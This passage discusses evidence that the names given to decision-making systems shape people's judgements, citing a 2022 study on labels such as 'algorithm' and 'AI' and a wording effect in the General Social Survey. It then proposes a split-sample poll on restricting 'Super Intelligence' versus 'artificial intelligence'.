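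Some experimental evidence suggests that names affect judgement. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they described systems that make decisions about people using different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name changed how complex participants thought the systems were and how they evaluated them, including how much they trusted them. The studies did not test "superintelligence". The participants were also laypeople, so the result is better evidence about public opinion than about legislators who have read a definition.

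Larger effects are possible when a word already divides people. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s about a quarter said "too little" for welfare, while more than 60 per cent said so for assistance to the poor. The two phrases don't cover exactly the same programmes, which may explain part of the gap. The federal government uses "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" for the same things, so a pollster could test the effect of the name more cleanly. The poll could ask 500 people whether Congress should restrict Super Intelligence and another 500 whether it should restrict artificial intelligence, and give both groups the statutory definition. With groups this size, a gap of more than about six percentage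 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.
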